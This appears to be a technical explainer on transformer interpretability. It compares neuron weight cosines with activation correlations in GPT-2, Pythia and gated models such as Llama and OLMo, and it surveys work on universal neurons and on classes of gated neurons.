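The weight test was a side result. In the January 2024 version of the paper, it takes up a few sentences and one figure in a section on findings that Gurnee and colleagues thought worth reporting but didn't fully understand. They moved that section to an appendix when they published the paper in a journal that June.

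### A pair that points in opposite directions

Gurnee and colleagues give a numerical value for only one cosine between two neurons. In GPT-2 medium, the output weights of neuron 2882 in the second-to-last layer and neuron 945 in the last layer have a cosine of −0.886.

They came across the pair while looking at neurons with unusually long weight vectors. Training penalises large weights, so they expected these neurons to be doing something important. Most turned out to be beginning-of-sequence neurons, but neuron 945, the fifteenth longest, affected the scores of different tokens more evenly than any other neuron in the model. A neuron in the last layer can affect only the prediction, so it is strange for one to have large weights and almost no direct effect on any token.

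Their explanation depends on the last layer normalisation, which divides the stream by its standard deviation just before the model computes the scores. Neuron 945 writes a long vector in a direction that has little direct effect on the scores. This raises the standard deviation, so the normalisation shrinks everything else in the stream, and the scores move closer together. If two tokens have scores of 4 and 0, the model gives the first a probability of 98%. Halving both scores lowers that to 88%, without changing which token is more likely.

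A test that fixed the neuron at higher activations and compared it with 20 ordinary neurons from the last two layers supports this. The standard deviation rose sharply, while the rank of the correct token hardly changed. Neuron 2882 lowered the standard deviation instead. GPT-2 small has an even more striking pair of this kind. However, raising neuron 945's activation sometimes made the predictions less spread out, so the explanation may be incomplete.

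A cosine of −0.886 is about 28 times the standard deviation expected for random directions in GPT-2 medium, so training clearly can bring two neurons' output weights close to the same line. The two vectors are still far from exact opposites. If they were equally long and both neurons fired equally strongly, the outputs would only partly cancel, leaving a sum 48% as long as either one.

Pairs like this complicate ablation, as duplicates do. In the journal version, Gurnee and colleagues warn that removing a single neuron can mislead if another neuron consistently cancels it. Removing one of them then produces an effect that the intact model never had.

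### What changes in larger models

The largest model in the weight test, GPT-2 medium, has 410 million parameters. Comparable weight measurements for larger models are hard to find, so most of the evidence about the effect of model size comes from activations.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 small might have more universal neurons because the number falls as models grow, though they treat this as an open question. Their own results fit this explanation poorly, because Pythia-160M has the same number of layers, dimensions and neurons as GPT-2 small, yet its share of universal neurons is almost the same as GPT-2 medium's. It also shows less weight similarity than GPT-2 small, even though random directions would give both models the same baseline because their dimensions match. Something other than size must be responsible for at least part of the gap, such as the training text, the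 use of dropout or the way the models encode position, but three models aren't enough to tell which.

Dravid and colleagues measured the effect of size much more thoroughly. They compared pairs of models of roughly equal size from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, ranging from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, and ran each pair on about 10 million tokens from the Pile. Because different families tokenize text differently, they averaged each neuron's activations over stretches of text that began and ended at a token boundary in both models.

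They counted two neurons as shared if each was the other's best match by activation correlation, and called these Rosetta neurons. The number of Rosetta neurons followed a power law,

R = c xᵅ

where x is the average number of neurons in the two models, c is a constant and the exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared ones, and their share of the total falls to 40% of what it was.

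Two checks suggest that this isn't a side effect of having more candidates. Untrained networks produced few matches, and the number didn't rise steadily with network size. Shuffling the positions of one model's activations, so that the two models' tokens no longer lined up, left only about 20 to 100 matches.

Larger models do have a smaller share of neurons in common, as Gurnee and colleagues suspected, but the number of shared neurons rises. The share also falls too slowly to explain their results. From GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium, these exponents predict a drop in the universal share from 4.16% to between 2.5% and 3.1%, but the measured share was 1.23%. The comparison is rough because the two papers define shared neurons differently.

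That difference in definition also affects how duplicates are counted. Suppose ten neurons in one model fire on "an", and all ten have the same best match in another model. Gurnee and colleagues' measure can count all ten as universal, but Dravid and colleagues would count a single pair, because the matching neuron has only one best match of its own. We therefore can't tell from Dravid and colleagues' power law whether larger models have more or fewer copies of a neuron.

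As Pythia models grow, the shared neurons' direct effects also concentrate on fewer tokens, while the average for the remaining neurons stays close to what a normal distribution would give. The shared neurons' strongest activations shift towards code and mathematics. All the Pythia models were trained on the same mix of text, so this shift doesn't come from larger models training on more of those subjects.

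To explain the power law, Dravid and colleagues treat a model as dividing a limited capacity among features, meaning things in the text that are useful to detect. They rank the features by importance and assume that the one at rank r has importance r^(−β), with β greater than 1. Let s_r measure how cleanly a single neuron isolates that feature. A model with N neurons then chooses the values of s_r to maximise

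Σ r^(−β) log(1 + s_r), with Σ s_r ≤ κN

where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that making a blurred feature clearer is worth more than perfecting one that is already clear. The best solution is s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for features ranked above a cutoff r₀, and zero for all the others. Using up the whole budget makes r₀ grow in proportion to N^(1/β). The number of features clean enough to recur in another model grows at the same rate, so exponents between 0.5 and 0.7 correspond to values of β between about 1.4 and 2.

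In this account, every feature clean enough to recur has its own neuron. The account doesn't include cases where several neurons respond to the same word, so its agreement with the measured power law is not evidence that larger models avoid duplicates.

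## How weight similarity relates to activation similarity

In GPT-2, many neurons appear to fire on the same inputs, yet very few have near-identical weights. Both can be true because a plain cosine between weights counts every direction of the residual stream equally, while a neuron's activations depend mostly on the directions in which real inputs vary. Figures below without a named source are direct calculations.

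### From weights to pre-activations

Take two neurons in the same layer with folded input weights w_i and w_j. On a normalised input n, their pre-activations are w_i · n + b_i and w_j · n + b_j. Let μ be the average of n over all tokens. The biases never change, so the first pre-activation differs from its own average by w_i · (n − μ), and the second by w_j · (n − μ). The covariance of the two pre-activations is the average product of these differences, which comes to

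cov(z_i, z_j) = w_iᵀ Σ w_j

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the layer's inputs, the average of (n − μ)(n − μ)ᵀ. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and its other entries record how pairs of coordinates vary together. Setting j equal to i gives the variance of a single pre-activation, w_iᵀ Σ w_i. The correlation is therefore

corr(z_i, z_j) = w_iᵀ Σ w_j / √(w_iᵀ Σ w_i · w_jᵀ Σ w_j)

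This is the cosine formula with Σ inserted into every dot product, so we can call it the covariance-weighted cosine. It is exact for any distribution of inputs.

If the inputs vary equally in all directions, Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, the multiple cancels, and the plain cosine remains. No other Σ makes the two agree for every pair. To see why, take two perpendicular vectors e and f of equal length. Their cosine is 0, so agreement requires eᵀ Σ f = 0. The vectors e + f and e − f are also perpendicular, and (e + f)ᵀ Σ (e − f) = 0 then forces eᵀ Σ e = fᵀ Σ f. The inputs must vary equally along e and f, and the same argument works for any such pair. (Layer normalisation leaves no variance along the all-ones direction, but centred weights have no component there, so that direction doesn't count.)

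When the variances are unequal, the two measures can even have opposite signs:

| Variances of the two coordinates | Input weights | Plain cosine | Pre-activation correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 1 | (1, 2) and (1, −2) | −0.6 | 0.92 |
| 1 and 100 | (3, 1) and (3, −1) | 0.8 | −0.83 |

The neurons in the first row have the same weight on the first coordinate and opposite weights on the second. The second coordinate has larger weights but hardly varies, so this difference has little effect on the correlation. The weighted dot product is 100 × 1 × 1 + 1 × 2 × (−2) = 96, and each pre-activation has variance 100 + 4 = 104, so the correlation is 96/104, or 0.92. In the second row, the neurons have opposite weights on the coordinate that varies most. The weighted dot product is 9 − 100 = −91, each variance is 109, and the correlation is −0.83.

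Both rows are extreme cases. If two weight vectors have cosine c, and the largest variance in any direction is κ times the smallest, then the generalised Wielandt inequality, a standard result about matrices, says that the correlation is at least

[(κ + 1)c − (κ − 1)] / [(κ + 1) − (κ − 1)c]

The second row reaches this limit exactly for κ = 100. With the same κ, a cosine of 0.99 guarantees a correlation of at least 0.33, and a cosine of 0.999 guarantees at least 0.90. A pair's correlation falls to the limit only if everything the neurons share lies in the direction with the least variance and everything that separates them lies in the direction with the most. Most pairs will be well above the limit, but you can't identify the ones near it from the cosine alone.

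The plain cosine also depends on the coordinates used for the weights. *Opening the AI black box* (2024) describes a whitening step that transforms a network's hidden states so that their covariance becomes the identity, then builds the inverse transformation into the weights applied to them so that the network's behaviour doesn't change. You could apply the same step between a transformer's layer normalisation and its neurons. The plain cosine of two neurons' input weights would then equal their pre-activation correlation.

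The covariance-weighted cosine is the same in either set of coordinates. Folding the layer-norm scale into the weights or centring them doesn't change it either, as long as you measure Σ on the vectors that the resulting weights multiply.

### How unevenly real inputs vary

A few directions often hold most of the variance in the residual stream. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured variance at the output of the middle block in ten models. The direction with the most variance held 70% of the total in Gemma-2-9B, the lowest share, 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, the highest, and 97% in GPT-2. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that 2 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions capture 90% of the variance after block 3.

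Those figures describe the stream before normalisation, but neurons receive it afterwards. The concentration comes mainly from massive activations, which are huge values in a few coordinates at a few token positions, and normalisation shrinks them. Suppose one token in a thousand has a stream vector 100 times as long as the rest, always pointing the same way. That vector accounts for about 91% of the variance. After normalisation gives every vector the same length, its share drops to about 0.1%.

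Leaving out the first token of each text can have a similar effect. Delisle and Tan found that this cut the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. The share remained at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B, so the first token can't be the whole explanation.

Two other papers measure something closer to the inputs neurons receive. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) scaled every stream vector to length 1 before measuring variance in six models with 6 to 32 billion parameters. Thirty of the roughly 5,000 directions accounted for 40% to 90% of the variance. The prompts all came from one kind of task, in which the model has to work from examples in the prompt. The analysis also pooled all layers, so some of that variance may come from differences between layers.

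In *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, Quemy (2026) found that two directions held 90% of the variance in GPT-2 small's final layer, even after normalisation. No feed-forward layer reads that vector, but the result shows that normalisation doesn't always spread variance evenly across directions. In Pythia-70m's final layer, by contrast, 309 of 512 directions were needed to reach 90%.

Quemy also gives the participation ratio, which is the square of the sum of the variances along the principal directions, divided by the sum of their squares. It equals 1 if all the variance is along one direction and d if the variance is spread equally across all d directions. The ratio was 113 for Pythia-70m and 1.4 for GPT-2 small.

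If weight vectors pointed in random directions, their pre-activation correlations would have a standard deviation of roughly one over the square root of this ratio. For Pythia-70m that gives 0.09, about twice the 0.044 expected for plain cosines. The approximation breaks down when the ratio is as low as 1.4. One direction then holds most of the variance, and more than half of random pairs would have a correlation above 0.5 or below −0.5.

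The evidence on small Pythia models conflicts. Quemy found no dominant direction at any of three depths in Pythia-70m, while Delisle and Tan reported one in a group of ten models that includes a version of Pythia-70m trained on deduplicated text. The results may differ because the samples included the first token of a text at different rates.

*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reviews older work showing that a model's vectors for unrelated words often crowd into a narrow cone. This can happen simply because the vectors share a large average. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found a coordinate in the language model XLNet that averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08. A shared average μ adds the constant w · μ to the pre-activation of a neuron with weights w, just as a bias would. This affects how often the neuron fires but doesn't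 change how its pre-activation correlates with another neuron's. So a narrow cone alone isn't evidence that plain weight cosines are misleading.

The formula needs Σ at the input of every feed-forward layer in GPT-2, and none of these papers measures it. Together, they make equal variance an implausible assumption, but the size of the resulting error will vary between models and layers.

### From pre-activations to activations

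The correlation formula covers only pre-activations. Extending it to activations requires an assumption about how the two pre-activations are jointly distributed. The usual idealisation is that they are jointly Gaussian, meaning that every weighted sum of them follows a normal distribution.

Suppose both pre-activations have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. *Kernel-Based Smoothness Analysis of Residual Networks* (2020) gives the average product of the two ReLU activations, crediting the result to Cho and Saul:

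average of ReLU(z_i) ReLU(z_j) = [√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ)] / 2π

To turn this into a Pearson correlation, subtract the product of the two averages and divide by the variance. Each activation averages 1/√(2π), and its square averages 1/2, so its variance is 1/2 − 1/(2π). After cancelling the factors of 2π, we get

corr(a_i, a_j) = [√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ) − 1] / (π − 1)

| Pre-activation correlation | ReLU activation correlation |
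|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 |
| 0 | 0 |
| −0.8 | −0.43 |
| −1 | −0.47 |

ReLU shrinks positive correlations a little because it discards everything below zero, including the places where the neurons agreed. It shrinks negative correlations more. Two neurons with exactly opposite pre-activations never fire together, but each outputs zero so often that their correlation is only −0.47. GELU gives nearly the same results for positive correlations, reducing 0.8 to 0.75 and 0.5 to 0.43.

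All this assumes that each neuron fires on half of all tokens. Biases change that, and the more selective two neurons are, the less a given pre-activation correlation says about whether they fire together. For ρ = 0.8:

| Both neurons fire above | Tokens on which each fires | Share of one neuron's firings in which the other fires too |
|---|---|---|
| the mean | 50% | 80% |
| 1 standard deviation | 16% | 62% |
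| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 43% |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.13% | 28% |

When the firing threshold is two standard deviations above the mean, each neuron fires on 43% of the inputs that activate the other, about 19 times the chance rate. The neurons are clearly related, but neither could replace the other, since each is inactive for more than half of the other's firings. Their ReLU activations have a correlation of 0.51, well below the 0.75 for neurons that fire half the time. To share 90% of their firings, two such neurons would need pre-activations with a correlation of about 0.994.

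*Principled Weight Initialisation for Input-Convex Neural Networks* (2023) calls the Gaussian assumption hard to justify when pre-activations correlate, but adopts it for lack of a better option. In trained language models, the assumption seems to describe most neurons fairly well. Gurnee and colleagues found that the pre-activations of non-universal neurons usually had a skew (a measure of lopsidedness) near 0 and a kurtosis (a measure of how much extreme values matter) near 3, as in a normal distribution. *Sparse Expansion and Neuronal Disentanglement* (2024) reports reasonably Gaussian outputs for most neurons in Pythia-1.4B and Llama 2 7B, along with a small group in every feed-forward block whose outputs are far from Gaussian.

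A Gaussian approximation fits universal neurons poorly. Gurnee and colleagues found that these neurons' pre-activations have very high skew and kurtosis, because they are usually well below zero and occasionally far above it. This matters because the apparent duplicates were found among the universal neurons.

For neurons like these, the nonlinearity can raise the correlation instead of lowering it. Suppose two ReLU neurons both detect a word that makes up 1% of tokens. Each has a pre-activation of 3 when the word is present and −3 otherwise, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The noise on the other 99% of tokens lowers the correlation of their pre-activations to 0.59. ReLU removes that noise, so the neurons fire on almost the same tokens and their activations have a correlation of 0.97. The Gaussian formula, which doesn't account for the word, would predict an activation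 correlation of 0.51 from the pre-activation correlation of 0.59.

A strict cutoff on pre-activation correlation would exclude some of the best matches. A search for duplicate neurons would work better with a low cutoff, followed by a comparison of activations for the pairs that pass.

### From activations to what the neurons write

At each token, neuron i adds a_i p_i to the stream, where p_i is its output weights, and neuron j adds a_j p_j. The dot product of these two contributions is a_i a_j (p_i · p_j). Only the activations change from token to token, so p_i · p_j comes outside the average. Dividing by the typical size of each contribution gives

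similarity of contributions = [average of a_i a_j / √(average of a_i² × average of a_j²)] × cos(p_i, p_j)

The factor in brackets is the cosine between the two lists of activations, without subtracting their averages. This identity is exact and requires no Gaussian assumption. If the activation cosine and the output cosine are both 0.8, the contributions have a similarity of 0.64.

Because ReLU activations are never negative, two unrelated neurons have a positive activation cosine even though their Pearson correlation is zero. For zero-mean Gaussian pre-activations with correlation ρ, *Neural Kernels Without Tangents* (2020) gives the cosine as [√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ)]/π, which is 0.32 when ρ is 0 and 0.83 when ρ is 0.8. The cosine between unrelated neurons is close to zero if they fire rarely. It is about 0.01 when both have thresholds two standard deviations above the mean.

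Even when the weight cosines are fixed, the similarity of two neurons' contributions depends on how often the neurons fire. Suppose two ReLU neurons have a cosine of 0.8 between their input weights and 0.8 between their output weights, and the inputs are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. If both neurons fire half the time, their activation cosine is 0.83, and their contributions have a similarity of 0.83 × 0.8 = 0.66. If both fire only when their weighted input is more than two standard deviations above its mean, the activation cosine is 0.52 and the similarity falls to 0.41. At 0.41, the best rescaled copy of one contribution would capture only about 17% of the other's average squared size.

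A low similarity doesn't mean that both neurons are necessary, because two neurons with identical activations can be merged whatever their output weights are. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) distinguishes upstream measures of similarity, which compare how units respond to inputs, from downstream measures, which compare how they affect what comes later. The contribution formula multiplies an upstream measure by a downstream one, so keeping the two factors separate is useful when looking for neurons to merge.

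The output cosine has the same weakness as the input cosine, because later layers don't respond equally to every direction. Quemy tested this by adding small vectors of equal length to GPT-2 small's final stream and measuring the change in its predictions with KL divergence. The divergence averaged 6.0 for eight directions chosen for their effect on predictions, 0.56 for eight random directions, and 0.12 for the eight directions with the most variance. Two neurons whose output weights differ only in directions that barely affect the predictions could have a low output cosine but practically the same effect.

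As before, you can in principle fix this by putting a matrix between the two output vectors that gives more weight to the directions that matter downstream, but the right matrix is harder to find here. At the final layer, you can work it out from the step that produces the predictions. In the middle of the model, it depends on how all the remaining layers use the output. When Quemy kept only 64 dimensions of layer 6, choosing them by their direct effect on the final scores gave a perplexity of 264, against 130 for keeping the dimensions with the most variance. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) Most analyses therefore use the plain output cosine.

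### Reading a high or a low cosine

If two neurons' input weights have a cosine of exactly 1, their pre-activations have a correlation of 1 on any data, though their activations can still differ if their biases or weight lengths do. When the cosine is slightly below 1, the guaranteed correlation depends on how much more the inputs vary in some directions than in others. A cosine of 0.8 alone guarantees very little about the correlation.

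A low cosine between two neurons' input weights is even weaker evidence that their activations differ. Neurons with perpendicular input weights can still have a pre-activation correlation above 0.9 if the direction with the most variance has more than 19 times the variance of the direction with the least, which seems likely in a residual stream where a few directions dominate. Selective neurons can also fire almost identically even when their pre-activations are only modestly correlated.

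If you can run the model on a sample of text, the covariance-weighted cosine is a better first screen than the plain one. If Σ is the covariance matrix of a layer's normalised inputs, recorded on that sample, and W is the matrix of the layer's input weights, then W Σ Wᵀ is the covariance matrix of the pre-activations. Dividing each entry by the square roots of the two matching diagonal entries gives the pre-activation correlation of every pair of neurons in the layer. *NerVE* (2026) computes the same covariance matrix directly from recorded pre-activations, without using Σ.

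Estimating Σ requires running the model, so you could correlate the activations directly instead. That is better for a shortlist of pairs, but Σ takes less computation when comparing all pairs. In GPT-2 small, each token adds 768² products to the running totals for Σ, compared with 3,072², or 16 times as many, for the correlations of a whole layer's neurons. You can also reuse Σ to test altered weights or to leave out particular directions.

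A few practical details affect the result:

- The sample needs many more tokens than the stream has dimensions. Otherwise some directions will appear to have no variance.
- Σ should come from the normalised inputs. *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (2026) recommends double precision for covariances of a raw stream with massive activations, because rounding errors in single precision can swamp the directions with the least variance.
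- For neurons in different layers, the numerator needs the covariance between the two layers' inputs, and each variance in the denominator needs its own layer's Σ.

Leaving out dominant directions is useful because they can make neurons look more alike than they are. Suppose two neurons each get 90% of their pre-activation variance from the same direction and the rest from unrelated sources. Their correlation is 0.9, but without that direction it is 0. The remaining 10% may be what matters, since Quemy found that removing the variation along the two directions that hold 90% of the variance in GPT-2 small's final layer did not harm its predictions.

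Delisle and Tan had the same problem with sparse autoencoders. Their autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left a third of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Computing the covariance-weighted cosine with and without the dominant directions would show which pairs of neurons match only because of those directions.

Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Are Two Networks the Same?* for a similarity measure that depends only on the model, not on data, because a sample can miss behaviour that rare inputs trigger. They trained an image classifier to label any picture of a house number containing a small black diamond as a 9. Comparing the model's behaviour on ordinary pictures before and after this training did not reveal the change, but their weight-based measure did.

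Their measure works only for networks that use multiplication in place of activation functions such as GELU, so it can't be applied to GPT-2. It equals the average agreement between two networks on Gaussian inputs with the same variance in every direction. A plain cosine equals a pre-activation correlation under the same assumption about inputs.

Still, the objection is a good reason to keep the plain cosine alongside the weighted one. When the weighted cosine is close to 1 and the plain cosine is low, the two pre-activations rise and fall together on text like the sample, but might not do so on other text.

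## Gated neurons, and the cosine between one neuron's own input and output

A neuron in GPT-2 or Pythia takes one dot product with the residual stream. In most recent open models, including the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, a neuron takes two dot products and multiplies them. Comparing two such neurons means comparing three pairs of vectors, and signs and lengths matter for only some of the pairs. Calculations below without a named source were done directly.

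### Three weight vectors

A gated neuron has gate weights, up weights and output weights. Its activation is

a = Swish(w_gate · x) (w_up · x)

and it adds a times w_out to the stream. Swish(z) is z/(1 + e^(−z)), which has nearly the same shape as GELU: Swish(3) is 2.86 and Swish(−1) is −0.27. Gemma models use GELU itself.

A plain GELU neuron's activation never falls below about −0.17, but a gated neuron's can be strongly negative because nothing limits the up factor. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that the same gated neuron can therefore add its output weights to the residual stream on one token and subtract them on another.

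To prepare the weights, you fold the normalisation scale into both the gate and up weights, and skip centring if the model doesn't subtract the mean. According to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026), Gemma 3 needs a further correction because it also normalises the feed-forward layer's output before adding it to the residual stream.

### When two gated neurons can merge

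Multiplying a neuron's up weights by any nonzero number c, positive or negative, and dividing its output weights by c leaves its contribution unchanged on every input. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) proves this and notes that any up bias must also be multiplied by c. When c = −1, the up weights and output weights change sign, and so does the activation on every token, but the neuron still adds the same vector to the residual stream.

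Now take two neurons with identical gate weights g, up weights u and cu, and output weights p and q. Together they add

Swish(g · x)(u · x) p + Swish(g · x)(cu · x) q = Swish(g · x)(u · x)(p + cq)

Suppose two neurons have the same gate weights g, up weights u and cu, and output weights p and q. A single neuron with gate weights g, up weights u and output weights p + cq produces the same output as the two added together. So two neurons with equal gates can be merged if their up weights lie along the same line, at any scale and with either sign.

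Gated neurons can also merge in a way that plain neurons can't. If two neurons have the same gate weights g and their output weights are p and cp, their sum is Swish(g · x)((u + cv) · x) p, which is a single gated neuron whatever the directions of the up weights u and v. The gate holds all of the neuron's nonlinearity, so two neurons with the same gate differ only in a linear part. If the output weights are instead p and q, and neither they nor the up weights are collinear, no single neuron with that gate can replace the pair, because the combined linear part, puᵀ + qvᵀ, has rank 2 and a single neuron's has rank 1.

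The gate can't be rescaled as freely. Breslow (2026), in *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention*, shows that when the gate function is Swish or GELU, multiplying the gate weights by a factor and dividing the up weights by the same factor generally changes the output. As with plain GELU neurons, the factor can't be moved out of the function. A longer gate vector makes the neuron switch on more sharply, and a very short one hardly gates at all, because Swish(z) is close to z/2 near zero. Two gates therefore have to match in length as well as direction, and in their biases if they have any.

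The shape of Swish near zero can change what a neuron does, as Gerstner and Schütze found in OLMo-7B. One neuron there normally suppresses the word "again". But when "again" is a plausible continuation and only weakly present in the stream, the gate's projection is slightly negative, so Swish's output is slightly negative too, and the neuron reinforces the word instead.

The sign of the gate cosine also matters. Because Swish(z) − Swish(−z) = z, two neurons with opposite gate weights, equal up weights and opposite output weights together add (g · x)(u · x)p, an ungated product that neither neuron can produce alone.

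### A pair that a signed search misses

Here are two neurons in a two-dimensional stream:

| | Gate | Up | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (2, 1) | (1, 3) | (4, 2) |
| Q | (2, 1) | (−2, −6) | (−2, −1) |

On the input (1, 1), both gates give 3, and Swish(3) is 2.86. P's up factor is 4, so its activation is 11.4 and it adds (45.7, 22.9). Q's up factor is −8, so its activation is −22.9, and multiplying that by (−2, −1) also gives (45.7, 22.9). The two neurons make the same contribution on every other input too, because Q is P with c = −2.

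The cosine between their up weights is −1, and so is the cosine between their output weights. A search for the highest signed cosine would rank Q last among P's possible partners on either set of weights. A search for high activation correlations would also miss the pair, because their correlation is −1.

Multiplying the up cosine by the output cosine solves the problem, since any sign flip affects both factors. For P and Q the product is (−1)(−1) = 1. If Q's output weights were (2, 1) instead, the product would be −1 and the two neurons' contributions would cancel on every input, so the model could drop both.

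A literal duplicate therefore needs a gate cosine near 1, gates of nearly equal length, and up and output cosines whose product is near 1. Pairs that can merge must meet the same gate conditions, but only one of the up and output cosines has to be near 1 or −1. It makes sense to compare gates first in both searches, because a gate mismatch rules out every merge described above.

### Effective encoders

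Shabalin and Piotrowski wanted a single reading direction for each neuron so they could compare neurons with the features of transcoders, which are separately trained sparse approximations of a feed-forward layer. They used w_up + w_gate for positive activations and w_up − w_gate for negative ones, and called these directions effective encoders.

To see where these come from, write g and u for the projections of the input on the gate and up weights. Swish(g) is already 98% of g when g is 4, so a strongly active neuron computes approximately g times u. This is bilinear, meaning linear in each factor when the other stays fixed. If the input changes slightly, the activation changes fastest along

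u w_gate + g w_up

When g and u are positive and about equal, that direction is w_up + w_gate. When u is negative and about as large as g in magnitude, it is w_up − w_gate. Shabalin and Piotrowski sampled 300 neurons from three layers of Gemma 3 4B and found that the average directions at high activations roughly matched these predictions. They also found that strong activations usually have a positive gate projection, and that their up projections are positive about as often as negative.

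The phrase "about equal" is a problem because the sum w_up + w_gate depends on the length of the up weights, which is arbitrary. The output weights can absorb any change in that length. For example, take a neuron whose gate and up weights are perpendicular and of length 1. Multiplying the up weights by 10 and dividing the output weights by 10 leaves the model's output unchanged, but the new effective encoder has a cosine of 0.77 with the old one. Training doesn't settle the length either. Shirodkar (2026), in *Dead-Direction Conditioners*, argues that Adam, a widely used optimiser, drifts along symmetries of this kind.

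Scaling both vectors to length 1 before adding them removes this dependence. Their sum then points in the direction where the product g times u is largest among inputs of a fixed length.

Even then, a match between effective encoders doesn't establish that two neurons are duplicates, because a sum doesn't record which vector was the gate. Suppose Q's gate weights are P's up weights and Q's up weights are P's gate weights. Their w_up + w_gate is identical. Breslow proves that such a swap generally changes the neuron: for the outputs to agree everywhere, σ(z)/z would have to be constant, which makes σ linear. With Swish, the agreement depends on the signs of the two projections:

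| Projection on P's gate | Projection on P's up weights | P's activation | Q's activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 11.8 | 11.4 |
| 4 | −3 | −11.8 | −0.6 |
| −3 | 4 | −0.6 | −11.8 |
| −4 | −3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

P and Q have nearly equal activations when both projections are strongly positive, and activations close to zero when both are strongly negative. When the signs differ, one neuron fires strongly and the other barely responds. If P's strong activations are half positive and half negative, as Shabalin and Piotrowski found to be typical, Q matches about half of them. With ReLU in place of Swish and two independent, normally distributed projections, the correlation between P and Q is exactly 0.5.

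### The cosine within one neuron

Some of the same papers also measure the cosine between a neuron's output weights and its own input weights, which is easy to mistake for a measure of redundancy. If this cosine is positive, the neuron adds more of the direction it detected when it fires, and if it is negative, the neuron removes some of that direction.

Kearney (2023), in *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models*, found the pattern while looking for neurons that pass information to later layers in GPT-2 medium and GPT-J. For most layers, the output weights lined up best with input weights in the same layer, often within a single neuron, although one would expect the best match in the next few layers. Kearney called neurons whose input and output weights align "preserve" neurons and those whose weights are opposed "erase" neurons.

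A test on a few neurons from an early layer of GPT-2 supported the names "erase" and "preserve". Removing one erase neuron made the layer's output along that neuron's reading direction follow what was already in the residual stream much more closely. Removing a preserve neuron made the same relationship disappear or reverse. The neurons were selected examples, so the test doesn't show how common this behavior is among neurons with such weights.

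Gurnee and colleagues compared the within-neuron cosine with how often each neuron's activation is above zero, in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium and Pythia-160M. Almost all the neurons that were active very frequently had strongly negative cosines. Most of these neurons were in the first quarter of the layers and were not universal. The cosines also seemed to stay between about −0.8 and 0.8. Gurnee and colleagues reported both patterns without explaining them.

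Even a neuron with a cosine of −0.8 between its input and output weights does more than erase its input direction. If its output vector has length 1, the part perpendicular to its input weights has length 0.6.

The within-neuron cosine doesn't measure redundancy between neurons. Suppose that in a four-dimensional stream, one neuron reads (1, 0, 0, 0) and writes (−0.8, 0.6, 0, 0), while another reads (0, 0, 1, 0) and writes (0, 0, −0.8, 0.6). Both have a within-neuron cosine of −0.8, but they read and write in entirely separate dimensions. Conversely, two exact copies of a neuron could both have a cosine of 0.

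### Six classes of gated neuron

Gerstner and Schütze applied the idea to 12 gated models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families, with roughly 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. A gated neuron has three within-neuron cosines, one for each pair of its gate, up and output weights. (Their paper calls the up weights w_in.) Flipping the signs of the up and output weights together doesn't change the cosine between them, but it reverses the sign of the gate weights' cosine with each. Gerstner and Schütze therefore kept the sign of the up-output cosine and took the absolute values of the other two.

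They treated a cosine as clearly different from zero if it was beyond 0.5 in either direction, which gives six classes. The last column, calculated from their counts, shows how the 352,256 neurons of OLMo-7B divide among them:

| Class | Up and output | Gate and output (absolute) | Share in OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | 0.07% |
| Conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | below 0.5 | 34.7% |
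| Depletion | below −0.5 | above 0.5 | 0.2% |
| Conditional depletion | below −0.5 | below 0.5 | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | between −0.5 and 0.5 | above 0.5 | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | between −0.5 and 0.5 | below 0.5 | 54.6% |

An enrichment neuron strengthens the direction it detects, and a depletion neuron weakens it. In the conditional versions, the gate reads a different direction and controls whether this happens. For example, a neuron might strengthen the direction for the word "review" only when the gate indicates that a verb is likely to come next. A proportional change neuron writes along its gate direction, and the up weights determine how much and with which sign. An orthogonal output neuron writes in a direction that it doesn't read. The paper labels a neuron "atypical" if the cosine between its gate and up weights doesn't fit the usual pattern for its class. The shares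 above include atypical neurons.

In every model, the median cosine between up and output weights was positive in the early-middle layers and negative at the end. In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of all neurons fell outside the orthogonal output class, and up to 50% did in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these were conditional enrichment neurons.

A cosine of 0.5 is 32 times the standard deviation for random directions in OLMo-7B's 4,096-dimensional stream, so chance can't account for these classes. The boundaries between them are still somewhat arbitrary, as Gerstner and Schütze acknowledge. One of their conditional enrichment neurons, which promotes "well", has a cosine of 0.60 between up and output weights and 0.41 between gate and output weights. If the threshold were 0.4 instead of 0.5, it would be an ordinary enrichment neuron. Many orthogonal output neurons also lean towards enrichment or depletion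 without reaching the threshold.

Gerstner and Schütze suggest that conditional enrichment neurons add related facts about a subject early on, and that depletion neurons later remove what the prediction doesn't need. They had not yet tested this by ablating neurons. Their detailed examples came from the last few layers and were neurons they expected to be interpretable.

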